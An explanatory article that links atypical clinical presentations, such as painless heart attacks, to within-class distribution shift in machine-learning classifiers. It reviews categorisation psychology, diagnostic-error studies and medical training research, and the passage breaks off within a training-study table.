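# Atypical members of familiar categories: why models miss them, and what medicine's experience suggests

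## What is an atypical presentation, and what makes it a distribution shift?

A heart attack happens when part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply. The typical patient has chest pain, but others have none and come in weak, sweating and short of breath. The disease is the same in both, but doctors call the second form an atypical presentation, meaning a case of a known condition that lacks its usual features or shows features usually seen in another. Doctors miss these cases more often than typical ones.

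Machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories, may have the same trouble. If nearly all the heart attacks a classifier learned from came with chest pain, it may do badly in a place where painless ones are common. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Atypical presentations are related to distribution shift, but the connection needs explaining because one atypical patient is not a shift.

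The medical term is loosely defined. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers on the subject and found a definition or a way of measuring atypicality in only 34. Even for the same disease, definitions differed. Several studies counted any heart patient without chest pain as atypical, while one counted only those whose main complaint was a sore or uncomfortable throat. For their own search, Harada and colleagues counted a case as atypical if the patient's age or sex, symptoms, test results or course of illness departed from the prototypical pattern for the final diagnosis. By this definition, a symptom such as breathlessness can be called atypical only after the cause is known, for example when it turns out to be a heart attack.

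### Typicality, prototypes and exemplars

The word "prototypical" comes from psychology. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that members of a category overlap the way relatives do. Each member shares some traits with some of the others, but few or no traits are common to all. This was an alternative to an older view, in which anything that meets a set of criteria belongs to the category, and every member belongs equally.

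They took six everyday categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles, with twenty items in each, and had 400 students list the attributes of the items, at a minute and a half per item. Each attribute was worth one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum over its attributes. These scores correlated closely with ratings of how well each item fitted people's idea of the category, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. For fruit the counts were 16 and zero. A second experiment looked at rival categories and found that more typical items also had less in common with members of other categories.

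How typical something is differs from how common it is. *Nature of Categories*, a psychology textbook chapter, illustrates this with rugs and tables. A person may see both every day, but a table is a much more typical piece of furniture. By the same reasoning, doctors on a ward for the very old might see painless heart attacks every week, but those heart attacks would still be atypical because they lack the pain most heart attacks cause.

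Psychologists disagree about how people store categories like these. The prototype account says that a learner keeps a summary of each category's most common features and assigns a new case to the category with the nearest summary. The exemplar account says that the learner remembers individual cases and compares the new case with those. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, turned the exemplar account into a formula. The chance of choosing a category equals the new case's total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to all remembered cases. The similarity between two cases is the product of one factor per feature, which is 1 if the feature matches and between 0 and 1 if it doesn't. If every mismatch has the same factor s, then one mismatch gives a similarity of s, two give s² and three give s³.

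Multiplying similarity across features helps an exemplar learner recognise atypical cases. If a new patient differs from one remembered heart attack patient in one feature and from another in three, the total similarity is s + s³. If the new patient differs from both in two features, the total is 2s², which is always less (the gap is s(1 − s)²). With s at 0.3, the totals are 0.327 and 0.18. Because a close match adds so much to the total, an exemplar learner who has seen a single painless heart attack has a fair chance of recognising the next. A prototype learner has averaged that patient with all those who had chest pain, so the prototype keeps little of the painless case to match against.

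It is still unclear which account fits people better, and people may use both prototypes and exemplars. Some experimental results seem to support prototypes. People classify a category's central pattern almost as well as the examples they trained on, even though they have never seen it, and over several days they forget the training examples faster than the central pattern. But Medin and Schaffer argued that exemplar memory could produce both results, and their model fitted the data better in four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces. An exemplar model also fitted better in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, where people learned to classify types of rock, even with large categories and delayed tests that should have favoured prototypes. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita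 and Zeithamova, 2020) used brain scans and found signs of both in different regions during a single learning task, although only the prototype signs remained at the final test.

*Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) puts the dispute in terms of probability, which makes it easier to apply to a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of category c given features x is proportional to p(x|c), how likely the category is to produce those features, times p(c), how common the category is. Learning a category then amounts to estimating p(x|c). A prototype learner assumes a fixed shape for p(x|c), for example a single bell curve with the prototype at its centre. An exemplar learner builds the estimate from individual cases and assumes no particular shape. Mixture models fall between the two. They give each category several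 bell curves of different weights, which suits a disease that comes in more than one form.

### Four kinds of clinical feature

Rosch and Mervis counted attributes like "has legs". For patients, Harada and colleagues sort features into four kinds:

- Primary features are the ones that textbooks always list, such as chest pain in a heart attack.
- Suggestive features are not on that list but still bring the disease to mind. Shock together with sudden fluid in the lungs makes a doctor think of a heart attack.
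- Uncommon features do belong to the disease but seldom appear, such as dizziness or fatigue in multiple sclerosis.
- Chameleon features are leading signs of some other illness. A sudden change in mental state is one when the real cause is a stroke.

Each kind can be present or absent, which allows sixteen combinations. Of the 34 papers with a definition or measure, 29 fitted one of four combinations, all of which lack the primary features. Harada and colleagues regard these as the high-risk patterns. The other five papers relied on somebody's judgement of how much the patient differed from what a doctor would expect of the disease.

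| Pattern | Features present | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggestive only | Fluid in the lungs as the only sign of a blocked heart artery | 5 |
| 2 | Suggestive and uncommon | New neurological symptoms from lung cancer in a patient with known chronic lung disease | 15 |
| 3 | Uncommon only | Throat discomfort as the only sign of a blocked heart artery | 8 |
| 4 | Uncommon and chameleon | Psychiatric symptoms as the only sign of a stroke | 1 |

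The last column counts papers, so it reflects what researchers chose to study rather than how often each pattern occurs or how dangerous it is. Pattern 4 could well be the most dangerous, though this is a guess. A missing primary feature makes a patient look less like a case of the right disease, which may at least puzzle the doctor, while a chameleon feature makes the patient look more like a case of a wrong one, so the doctor may accept that diagnosis without being puzzled. Harada and colleagues say that the patterns still need validation, and they advise against using the scheme as a numerical score.

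### A class as a mixture of subtypes

Let y stand for a class (heart attack), x for the features of a case, and k for a subtype, which is a distinct group of cases inside the class. Then

p(x|y) = Σₖ wₖ p(x|y,k)

Here wₖ is subtype k's share of the class, and the shares add to one. p(x|y,k) describes how patients of that subtype tend to look. In a within-class shift, the meaning of the label stays the same, but the shares wₖ change between training and use, or a subtype appears whose share in training was zero.

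Most of the machine-learning literature uses a broader notion. *Mind the GAP* (2024) describes training data as a weighted mix of groups, and uses the term subpopulation shift when the test data come from the same groups with different weights. This includes changes in how common each class is as well as changes within classes, so *Change is Hard* (2023) separates the effect of the class from the effect of other attributes. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) specifies that cases of a given class and subtype must look the same in the training and test data.

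The extreme case of an atypical presentation is a subtype that is absent from the training data. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, formalize this by requiring every broad category to have some subtypes that are in the training data and some that are not. In their toy example, a model learns "vehicle" from airplanes and automobiles and "animal" from birds and cats, and then has to classify a ship and a deer. It only has to get the broad label right, which is "vehicle" for the ship and "animal" for the deer.

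On these definitions, an atypical patient belongs to a subtype that is rare or absent in the training data. If painless cases make up a tenth of heart attacks in both the training records and the hospital that uses the model, there is no shift. The model may still do badly on those cases, and a good average will hide this. A shift occurs when that proportion changes, for example because the hospital has older patients than the training records.

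Here is how much that can matter. Take a model that catches 95% of typical cases and 50% of atypical ones. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it catches, is the average of the two figures weighted by the shares. With typical cases at 90% of the class and atypical ones at 10%:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

Now move the same model to a place where the two subtypes are equally common:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

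The model is the same in both places. In the first, it misses 95 of every 1,000 cases. Atypical patients make up only a tenth of the cases there but account for 50 of the 95 misses. In the second, it misses 275 of every 1,000 cases, and 250 of those are atypical.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace this observation in medicine to 1978 and complain that people who read test results often overlook it. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) give a clear example in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*. Suppose that 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis carry the antibody rheumatoid factor, and that a test detects it perfectly. The test's sensitivity is then 80%, which is simply the share of patients with the antibody-positive subtype. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody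 is more common when the disease starts later, so the same test is more sensitive in older patients.

The consequences affect individual patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One report, which compared people from an orthopaedic clinic with hospital patients known to be infected, gives the test 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity (the share of non-cases correctly cleared). A second report, from the general population, gives 72% and 92%. If a tenth of the doctor's own patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and a 50% chance by the second's. The hard cases in this example are borderline rather than atypical, but the test's average accuracy changes for the same reason.

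### Other shifts, and other kinds of difficult case

Covariate shift and label shift, two better-known kinds of shift, each hold fixed something that a within-class shift usually changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the look of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, an influenza season would make flu more common without changing how it presents.

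A within-class shift changes p(x|y) by definition, so it cannot be label shift. It usually changes p(y|x) too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are having heart attacks. Ten of the 100 are breathless without pain, and so are 45 of the other 900. A breathless, painless patient then has a 10 in 55 chance of a heart attack, about 18%. If the painless form grows to half of all heart attacks and nothing else changes, the chance becomes 50 in 95, about 53%. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) treats the general problem and shows that correcting for covariate shift or for label shift leaves an error when the real change is in the shares of hidden subgroups.

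A within-class shift does count as covariate shift when each input has only one possible right answer, because p(y|x) then cannot change. This is true of many image tasks. A clear photograph of a ship shows a vehicle however common ships are in the data. Medical classes overlap far more, because different diseases can cause the same symptoms.

The two forms of within-class shift also differ in how well reweighting can correct them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive a correction that weights each subgroup by its new share divided by its old share. A subtype missing from the training data has an old share of zero, so the ratio is undefined and no reweighting can make up for the omission.

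A new subtype also differs from an unknown class, because its correct label is already on the model's list. A painless heart attack, for example, is still a heart attack. Hodge and colleagues mention a traffic-sign detector for the European market that is shown a Chinese sign. The correct label may not be on the detector's list, and then the best it can do is flag the sign.

An atypical presentation is different from a rare disease, since a rare disease can look the same in every patient and a common one can appear in an unfamiliar form. Rarity is a matter of p(y), how often the disease occurs, while atypicality is a matter of p(x|y), how likely a presentation is given the disease. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) measures the two separately.

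A case with too little information differs from both an atypical case and a rare one. Kostopoulou, Delaney and Munro (2008), in *Diagnostic difficulty and error in primary care*, list atypical presentations, non-specific presentations and very low prevalence as separate sources of difficulty for family doctors. A note that reads "feels unwell, no fever" would fit dozens of conditions, and the remedy is to ask more questions. The distinction is easy to lose when writing a vignette, a short written case used to test a doctor or a model. A vignette describes an atypical heart attack if it states that the patient has no chest pain. If the writer just deletes the chest pain from a typical case, the patient may still have it, so the vignette doesn't test the atypical presentation the writer intended.

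### A missed case does not prove a prototype

A missed atypical case does not prove that the doctor or model compared the patient with a stereotype.

Suppose disease A affects 10 patients in every 1,000 and disease B affects 100. A certain pattern of symptoms appears in 5% of patients with A and 50% of patients with B. Out of 1,000 patients, an average of 0.5 have A with this pattern and 50 have B with it, so a patient with the pattern is 100 times more likely to have B. One factor of ten comes from A being the rarer disease, and the other comes from the pattern being atypical of A. A guesser who knew every frequency perfectly would choose B each time and miss every patient who has A in this form. An exemplar learner with a representative memory would nearly always choose B too, because it would have stored 100 such cases of B for each one of A.

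Testing whether a learner relies on prototypes requires a pattern that is atypical of A but still makes A the more likely diagnosis. If the pattern still appears in 5% of patients with A but in only 0.1% of patients with B, then 0.5 patients per 1,000 have A with the pattern and 0.1 have B with it, so A is five times likelier. A learner who knew these frequencies would say A. A learner who only compared the patient with the average patient for each disease might still say B, and that error would suggest reliance on prototypes.

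The doctor should still consider A. In the first example, one in 101 patients with the pattern has it. If a test for A is reliable, and missing one case does more harm than 101 tests cost, everyone with the pattern should be tested. That could easily be true of a deadly disease with a cheap blood test. A doctor who says "probably B" and orders the test for A is then right to do both, but a model that outputs only the most likely diagnosis still misses the patient who has A.

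## How often does medicine miss atypical presentations, and in whom?

The evidence is most extensive for heart attacks, because hospitals in many countries contribute to registers of them. Strokes come second. Most other diseases have only a few small studies.

### Heart attacks without chest pain

*Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000) is based on an American register of 434,877 people with confirmed heart attacks at 1,674 hospitals between 1994 and 1998. A third of them, 142,445 people, had no chest pain when they arrived. These patients came in later than the others, got less treatment and died more often.

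| | No chest pain | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay before reaching hospital | 7.9 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Confirmed diagnosis of heart attack at admission | 22.2% | 50.3% |
| Clot-dissolving drug, or a procedure to open the artery | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| Aspirin | 60.4% | 84.5% |
| Beta-blocker (slows the heart) | 28.0% | 48.0% |
| Heparin (thins the blood) | 53.4% | 83.2% |
| Died in hospital | 23.3% | 9.3% |

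The painless third of the patients accounted for about 55% of the deaths.

Missed diagnoses can't explain all of the extra deaths among the painless patients, who were seven years older on average and more likely to have heart failure already (26.4% against 12.3% of the others). After adjustment for differences between the groups, their odds of dying were still 2.21 times as high, but that figure doesn't separate the harm done by late treatment from the harm done by a worse heart attack. Some of the delay also came before any doctor was involved. These patients waited over two and a half hours longer to come in, presumably because they too expected a heart attack to hurt.

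The diagnosis row counts only diagnoses confirmed at admission, so it leaves out patients whose doctors suspected a heart attack but were still waiting for blood tests. Even among patients with chest pain, only half had a confirmed diagnosis at that point. The 22.2% therefore doesn't mean that doctors had overlooked heart attacks in the other 77.8%.

Brieger, Eagle and colleagues (2004) counted misses more directly in *Acute coronary syndromes without chest pain, an underdiagnosed and undertreated high-risk group*. Their register covered 20,881 patients in 14 countries with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the heart runs short of blood but the muscle survives. Of these, 1,763 (8.4%) had no chest pain, and doctors at first failed to recognise the syndrome in 23.8% of them. The figure for patients with chest pain was 2%, according to ISHN's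 *Beware of painless heart attacks*, a news report on the study. Doctors therefore missed roughly 420 patients without chest pain and 380 with it, so about half of the missed patients came from the twelfth who had no chest pain.

In that register, 13% of patients without chest pain died in hospital, compared with 4.3% of those with it. The risk for patients without chest pain depended partly on their main symptom. After adjustment, the odds of dying were 2.0 times as high for fainting or nearly fainting, 1.6 times for nausea or vomiting and 1.4 times for breathlessness. Sweating was the only main symptom not associated with higher risk.

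One register has 33% of patients without chest pain and the other 8.4%, probably partly because they enrolled patients differently. Canto and colleagues started from confirmed heart attacks, while Brieger and colleagues enrolled people who came to hospital with a suspected coronary syndrome, and a patient without chest pain is less likely to arouse that suspicion. A third study, by Coronado, Pope and colleagues (2004), also looked at patients with suspected coronary syndromes, in emergency departments. According to the summary in *Clinical Decisionmaking*, 9.8% of the heart attack patients in that study had no pain, and 51% of those went to a critical care unit, compared with 67% of the patients with pain.

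The wording of the definition matters at least as much. In *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, which covers 3,501 heart attacks, almost 40% of patients were atypical if the term means lacking "typical" chest pain, but only 4.8% were if it means having no pain in either the chest or the upper abdomen. Narrow definitions can also pick out groups at much higher risk of misdiagnosis. Harada and colleagues report that in the study that counted only throat discomfort as atypical, doctors had misdiagnosed 57% of the patients with that symptom.

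### Strokes that don't look like strokes

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning that a blocked artery starves part of the brain of blood. The rest are bleeds. The familiar signs of stroke are a drooping face, weakness on one side and slurred speech. *Missed Diagnosis of Ischemic Stroke in the Emergency Department* (Shake and Oostema, 2018) begins with a less typical patient, a 62-year-old woman who has trouble walking after five hours of constant vertigo. Her dizziness gets worse when she moves her head, so a doctor could easily attribute it to the inner ear.

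*Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke*, a study of one Japanese hospital, reports that earlier studies found emergency departments missed 10% to 20% of ischaemic strokes. The hospital's rate was similar, but the study counted a stroke as missed even if the doctor had listed it as a possibility, for example by writing "probably the inner ear, possibly a stroke". Most of the earlier studies did not count such cases as missed, and by that rule the hospital missed only 6.1%.

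Harada and colleagues list two quite different figures for how many missed strokes were atypical. In a study of 189 American patients, 79.3% of those whose stroke was missed had non-traditional symptoms. In a study of malpractice claims, 35.7% of the diagnostic errors involved only atypical symptoms. The second figure excludes cases that also had typical symptoms, which would lower it. Malpractice claims are also an unusual sample, because a patient whose doctor overlooked an obvious stroke has a better case in court than one whose stroke was hard to spot.

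The weakness of case records like these is that somebody has to decide afterwards what counted as atypical. An experiment avoids this by fixing the diagnosis and the symptoms in advance. For *Evaluating Acute Stroke Diagnosis Using Simulation Scenarios*, Liberman, Apley and colleagues (2025) wrote four basic cases: a typical ischaemic stroke, an atypical one, a bleed in the brain, and a complex migraine that resembles a stroke. They then varied twelve details that might affect the diagnosis, such as the patient's age, a history of seizures or an interruption during the examination. Twenty-seven physicians, 12 from neurology and 15 from emergency medicine, worked through 100 simulated assessments and gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each.

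Harada and colleagues report that physicians diagnosed the typical stroke correctly in every assessment, but 35% misdiagnosed the atypical one. The physicians also missed the bleed 36% of the time and called the migraine a stroke 83% of the time. The migraine errors show that they were not simply reluctant to diagnose strokes. They may have been judging by resemblance, but a doctor who thinks a missed stroke is worse than a false alarm would also overdiagnose stroke in the migraine case, so the result doesn't establish how they reasoned.

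The experiment has two limits. Each case had only about 25 assessments if they were spread evenly, so a figure like 35% could be far off. Also, the "atypical" stroke was one with mild symptoms, which may be the usual signs in a faint form, so it was partly a case with too little information. Consistent with this, the physicians' confidence depended on whether a witness could tell them what had happened, and distractions affected their confidence more when there was no witness.

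### A urinary infection without urinary symptoms

A urinary infection usually makes urination painful or frequent. In one of the studies that Harada and colleagues reviewed, Komagamine and colleagues (2022) looked at 285 patients in Japan, with a median age of 82, whose urinary infections had spread bacteria into the blood. Patients with no new urinary symptoms or signs counted as atypical, and doctors were less likely to diagnose them correctly.

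This is a fairly clean example because the patients all had bacteria in their blood, which is strong evidence of a real infection whatever symptoms they did or didn't report. But the study covers only severe infections.

It is still somewhat unclear what "no urinary symptoms" means in a patient of 82. *Diagnostic errors in older patients* (Kunitomo, Harada and colleagues, 2025) attributes the higher frequency of errors in old age to other illnesses, ambiguous symptoms and difficulty communicating. A confused patient may have pain but not report it, in which case the presentation would be incomplete rather than atypical.

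### The link across diseases

Of the 56 papers that Harada and colleagues reviewed, 55 linked atypical presentations with diagnostic error or delay. The exception in their table is a German study of 87 people with achalasia, a disorder of the gullet, in which patients with and without atypical symptoms had waited about equally long for a diagnosis.

The count of 55 papers to 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the 55 vary a lot in what they show. In 31 of them, errors were more frequent among atypical cases or atypical cases more frequent among errors. Nine found that atypical cases took longer to diagnose, and one found that presentations were more atypical in misdiagnosed patients. The other 14 report only that someone, such as a doctor recalling their own mistakes, considered atypical presentation a contributing factor. The way papers were selected also favours a link. Harada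 and colleagues read 237 papers in full and excluded 163 because they didn't investigate the link. Those 163 would include any paper whose researchers looked for a link, found none and left it out of the write-up.

The papers also cover a narrow range of diseases. Of the 40 that concern particular diseases, 21 concern the heart and blood vessels. Because the papers define atypicality differently or not at all, nobody can combine them into one figure for how much an atypical presentation raises the risk.

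In *Diagnostic errors in patients admitted directly from new outpatient visits*, Watanabe, Miyagami and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 321 patients admitted to a Tokyo university hospital from a first outpatient visit. Two physicians checked each record independently with a standard questionnaire and found 39 diagnostic errors. The presentation was atypical in 64.1% of the cases with an error and 29.4% of those without one.

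Those percentages can be converted into a patient's risk of error. Of the 39 patients with a diagnostic error, 25 (64.1%) were atypical, as were 83 (29.4%) of the other 282, making 108 atypical patients in all. Doctors made an error in 25 of those 108 (23%), and in 14 of the 213 typical patients (7%). An atypical patient was therefore about three and a half times as likely to get a wrong or late diagnosis, although more than three quarters of atypical patients got a correct one on time.

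Watanabe and colleagues recorded both atypical presentations and uncommon diseases, so their study also helps separate the two. Uncommon diseases had more errors in the simple comparison, but after adjustment for the other factors, only atypicality of the two had a clear effect, with 4.12 times the odds of an error. This evidence is weak because the analysis had only 39 errors for about ten factors, and the plausible range for the odds ratio is wide, from 1.81 to 9.40.

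A more atypical presentation isn't always more likely to be misdiagnosed. *Prevalence of atypical presentations among outpatients and associations with diagnostic error* covers 930 Japanese outpatients, of whom 21.7% had atypical presentations by a liberal criterion and 6.7% by a conservative one. Atypical presentation was associated with diagnostic error under the liberal criterion, but the association weakened under the conservative one, and errors were most common in slightly to moderately atypical cases. Perhaps doctors think harder about a very strange case and mistake a slightly strange one for something ordinary. Chance explains the pattern equally well, because only about 62 patients met the conservative criterion, and at the study's error rate of 2.8% one would expect about two errors among them.

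### Who is affected

In nearly all of these studies, atypical presentations are more common among older people. The patients without pain in Canto and colleagues' register averaged 74.2 years old, compared with 66.9 for the rest, and Brieger and colleagues found a similar gap. In a 1989 American autopsy study that Harada and colleagues include, errors were attributed to atypical presentation in 17% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones.

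Heart attack patients with diabetes were also somewhat more likely to have no chest pain. In the register, about 38% of them had none, compared with 31% of patients without diabetes. They made up 32.6% of patients without chest pain and 25.4% of those with it. The usual explanation is that diabetes damages the nerves that carry pain.

Textbooks describe many rashes as red, but on brown or black skin the same inflammation may look purple, grey or dark brown. Such rashes are ordinary on darker skin, and a doctor in Lagos sees them every day, but a doctor who learned mainly from pictures of pale skin will find them atypical. The review by Harada and colleagues covers only internal medicine, so it has little on skin disease and no figure for how often this leads to a missed diagnosis.

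The evidence on women is less consistent. In the Tokyo study, women's odds of suffering an error were about a fifth of men's after adjustment, and Watanabe and colleagues had no firm explanation. But *Diagnostic accuracy of telestroke consultation*, a study of remote stroke assessments in Louisiana, links misdiagnosis with being female, being younger and having a milder stroke. Whether heart attacks are missed more often in women is also disputed.

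### Do women's heart attacks look different?

Heart attack registers seem to show that women are more likely than men to arrive without chest pain. In Canto and colleagues' study, women were 49% of the patients without chest pain and 38% of those with it. *Myocardial Infarction Symptom Presentation* (Boyle, 2012) summarises a later study by Canto's team that found the same pattern.

However, most women in the first register did have chest pain, even though people cite that study for the opposite view. We can calculate from its figures that about 39% of the women and 29% of the men had none. Age explains some of this gap, since women tend to have heart attacks later in life and older patients of both sexes have less pain.

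Other studies find a much smaller difference. The review *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which 88.3% of younger women and 92.4% of younger men had chest pain. In *Presenting symptoms in men and women diagnosed with myocardial infarction*, Ferry, Anand and colleagues (2019) asked 1,941 patients with a suspected coronary syndrome about their symptoms directly, and 92% of the women and 91% of the men reported chest pain. Among those who were having a heart attack, typical symptoms were more common in women (69 of 90, or 77%) than in men (109 of 184, or 59%).

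The way symptoms get into the data may explain part of the disagreement. Registers usually contain what a doctor wrote down, and a doctor who expects a woman's pain to be atypical may write that it was. The label can also depend on which doctor applies it. In *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, the share of patients with "typical" pain in one major type of heart attack was about 15% higher when cardiologists assessed them than when emergency physicians did. Written notes also leave things out. In *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management*, software searched discharge summaries from a hospital in Pakistan and, among those that described any symptoms, found chest pain for only 56% of women and 69% of men. A medical model trained on such notes would learn the doctors' habits of description along with the disease.

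There is a good objection to Ferry and colleagues' study too, because it included only patients whom somebody already suspected of having a heart problem. A woman who came in exhausted and sick, but didn't raise that suspicion, would not have been among the 1,941. If there are many such women, the study would find equal rates of chest pain whether or not the true rates are equal.

Women seem to have more symptoms besides chest pain. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 10,730 patients, found nausea and vomiting at 1.4 times the rate in men, palpitations at 1.67 times and shoulder pain at 1.78 times. When a woman has both chest pain and nausea, doctors may take the nausea as a sign of a stomach complaint and overlook the chest pain, the main textbook symptom of a heart attack. Relias Media's *AMI in Young Women Usually Presents With Chest Pain, Other Symptoms*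 (2018) describes a study of young heart attack patients in which chest pain was the main symptom in both sexes, but clinicians were less likely to attribute the women's symptoms to heart disease. Al Hamid, Beckett and colleagues (2024) reviewed 19 studies in *Gender Bias in Diagnosis, Prevention, and Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases* and found that doctors sometimes mistook women's heart symptoms for anxiety or stomach trouble and offered women fewer tests.

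A rough calculation suggests that the difference in chest pain alone would make women only about a quarter more likely than men to be missed. Suppose doctors miss 24% of patients without chest pain and 2% of patients with it, as in Brieger and colleagues' register, and treat women and men alike. If 88.3% of women and 92.4% of men have chest pain, doctors will miss about 4.6% of the women and 3.7% of the men, a ratio of about 1.25. The ratio hardly changes with Canto and colleagues' much higher figures for patients without chest pain, which give about 10% of women and 8% of men missed.

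If the true ratio is much higher than that, there must be another cause. *Sex-Based Differences in the Presentation of Myocardial Infarction*, a case report, cites a study of 563 people in which about 30% of women's heart attacks had gone undiagnosed, nearly double the 16% of men's. This is one small study, cited second-hand, and the case report attributes the gap mainly to the patients' vaguer symptoms. Still, biased interpretation probably matters at least as much as missing chest pain. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint document of European, American and international heart organisations, now treats chest pain as about equally sensitive in both sexes and discourages the word "atypical".

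### Hindsight and missing patients

The reviewers in Tokyo used the final diagnosis to judge whether a presentation was typical, and they also decided whether the first doctor had made an error. A reviewer who knows that a doctor missed a case of pneumonia may look for something odd about the patient, and most patients have something odd about them. The reviewer might have called the same patient typical if the doctor had got the diagnosis right. This would make atypicality and error appear linked even if they weren't. The two reviewers agreed in 98.1% of cases on whether there was an error, but hindsight could have biased them both in the same way.

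Sometimes the way a study selects cases determines its result. An Indian study of atypical leprosy in Harada and colleagues' table reports that doctors at first misdiagnosed all 18 patients. Its title describes the cases as unusual presentations "resulting in delayed diagnosis". If patients were included only when their diagnosis had been delayed, the misdiagnosis rate was almost bound to be 100%.

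Researchers have found some ways round this. In a Swiss study of 755 emergency patients, the diagnosing physicians rated typicality at the time, so hindsight couldn't affect their ratings. A rating of "atypical" predicted well that the diagnosis would later change. But the doctors were rating how well the patient fitted the diagnosis they had just made, and a patient with the wrong diagnosis may fit it badly while being a typical case of the right one. A Chinese study of blood clots in the lung instead counted patients as atypical if they had low scores on two standard risk measures. The misdiagnosed patients were more atypical by that definition too. Along with the stroke experiment, these results make it unlikely that hindsight produces the whole link between atypicality and misdiagnosis, though it may well inflate it.

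Patients missing from the records can bias the results the other way, because a study can count a missed heart attack only if someone eventually finds it. Suppose 1,000 people have heart attacks, 800 with chest pain and 200 without, and doctors at first miss 5% of the painful cases (40 people) and 30% of the painless ones (60 people). Half of the missed painful cases are later discovered, but only a fifth of the missed painless ones. The records will then show 780 painful heart attacks with 20 misses, a rate of 2.6%, and 152 painless ones with 12 misses, a rate of 7.9%. Doctors were actually six times as likely to miss a painless heart attack as a painful one, but the recorded rate is only about three times as high.

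Death rates may instead be biased upwards. People who have a mild, painless heart attack and recover at home never enter a hospital register, so the painless patients who do are probably sicker than painless patients in general. The 23.3% death rate among painless patients in Canto and colleagues' register may therefore overstate the danger of painless heart attacks as a whole. Watanabe and colleagues left out the few patients who never got a final diagnosis, and these may have been the hardest cases.

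Autopsies include some of the patients missing from registers, because a pathologist can find a heart attack that no doctor suspected. In a Hungarian autopsy study of 97 people, half of those whose heart attack had gone unrecognised had presented atypically, against 15% of those with a correct diagnosis. An American study of 100 people also found that doctors were less likely to have diagnosed the atypical cases before death. The link between atypical presentation and missed diagnosis therefore holds among these patients too. But autopsies only include people who died, so these studies also exclude anyone who survived an undiagnosed heart attack.

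## How was medical training changed, and did it help?

Medical schools and hospitals have tried several ways to make doctors better at diagnosing atypical cases. Some raised students' scores, but one popular method raised scores in one trial and lowered them in another. Nearly all the tests used written cases or images, so they didn't measure whether patients got better diagnoses.

### Prototypes in doctors' memory

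*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, a 2020 review, credits Georges Bordage and Rose Zacks with the proposal, published in 1984, that doctors store diseases as prototypes. Bordage had already tested the idea in his 1982 dissertation, *The Cognitive Structure of Medical Knowledge*, which Zacks directed. He ran four experiments with 100 medical students who had not yet worked on the wards and 77 experienced general practitioners. The participants listed the disorders that belong to 14 categories, such as respiratory disorders, and rated how good an example each disorder was. They rated pneumonia, for instance, as a better example of a respiratory disorder than sinusitis.

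Bordage then applied Rosch and Mervis's method and had people list the attributes of each disorder. Hardly any attribute applied to every disorder in a category. More typical disorders tended to share more attributes with the rest of their category, but the correlation was weaker than for furniture or fruit, with a median of about 0.6. Typicality also didn't simply follow experience. In ten of the 14 categories, the disorders that people named most readily were not the ones family doctors see most often.

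In the last experiment, 14 students and 14 doctors marked statements such as "Diabetes mellitus is a kind of endocrine disorder" as true or false. Doctors wrongly rejected 3.1% of the true statements about typical disorders and 18.1% of those about less typical ones. Students wrongly rejected 1.6% and 26.9%, respectively. Both groups also took longer to judge the statements about less typical disorders.

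These results concern how typical a disease is of its category, not how typical a patient's case is of the disease. Sinusitis, for example, is an atypical respiratory disorder even when the patient has a textbook case. Bordage left open whether doctors diagnose typical disorders more easily in real patients.

Frank Papa's experiments address the question more directly, because they vary how typical each case is of its disease. Papa and Li (2015), in *Evidence of the preferential use of disease prototypes over case exemplars*, tested 117 students in their third month of medical school on nine causes of chest pain, including heart attack, pneumonia and a strained muscle. Specialists estimated how often each symptom occurs in each disease, and software used the estimates to generate cases and score how closely each one matched the average patient. The test had three cases per disease, with high,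 medium and low typicality.

Between two sittings of the test, the students had an hour and a half of training. They studied the usual features of the nine diseases and diagnosed 36 practice cases, four per disease, with feedback after each case.

| Typicality of the case | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical | 51.5% | 69.8% | 18.3 |
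| Middling | 41.9% | 57.7% | 15.8 |
| Least typical | 31.7% | 52.3% | 20.6 |

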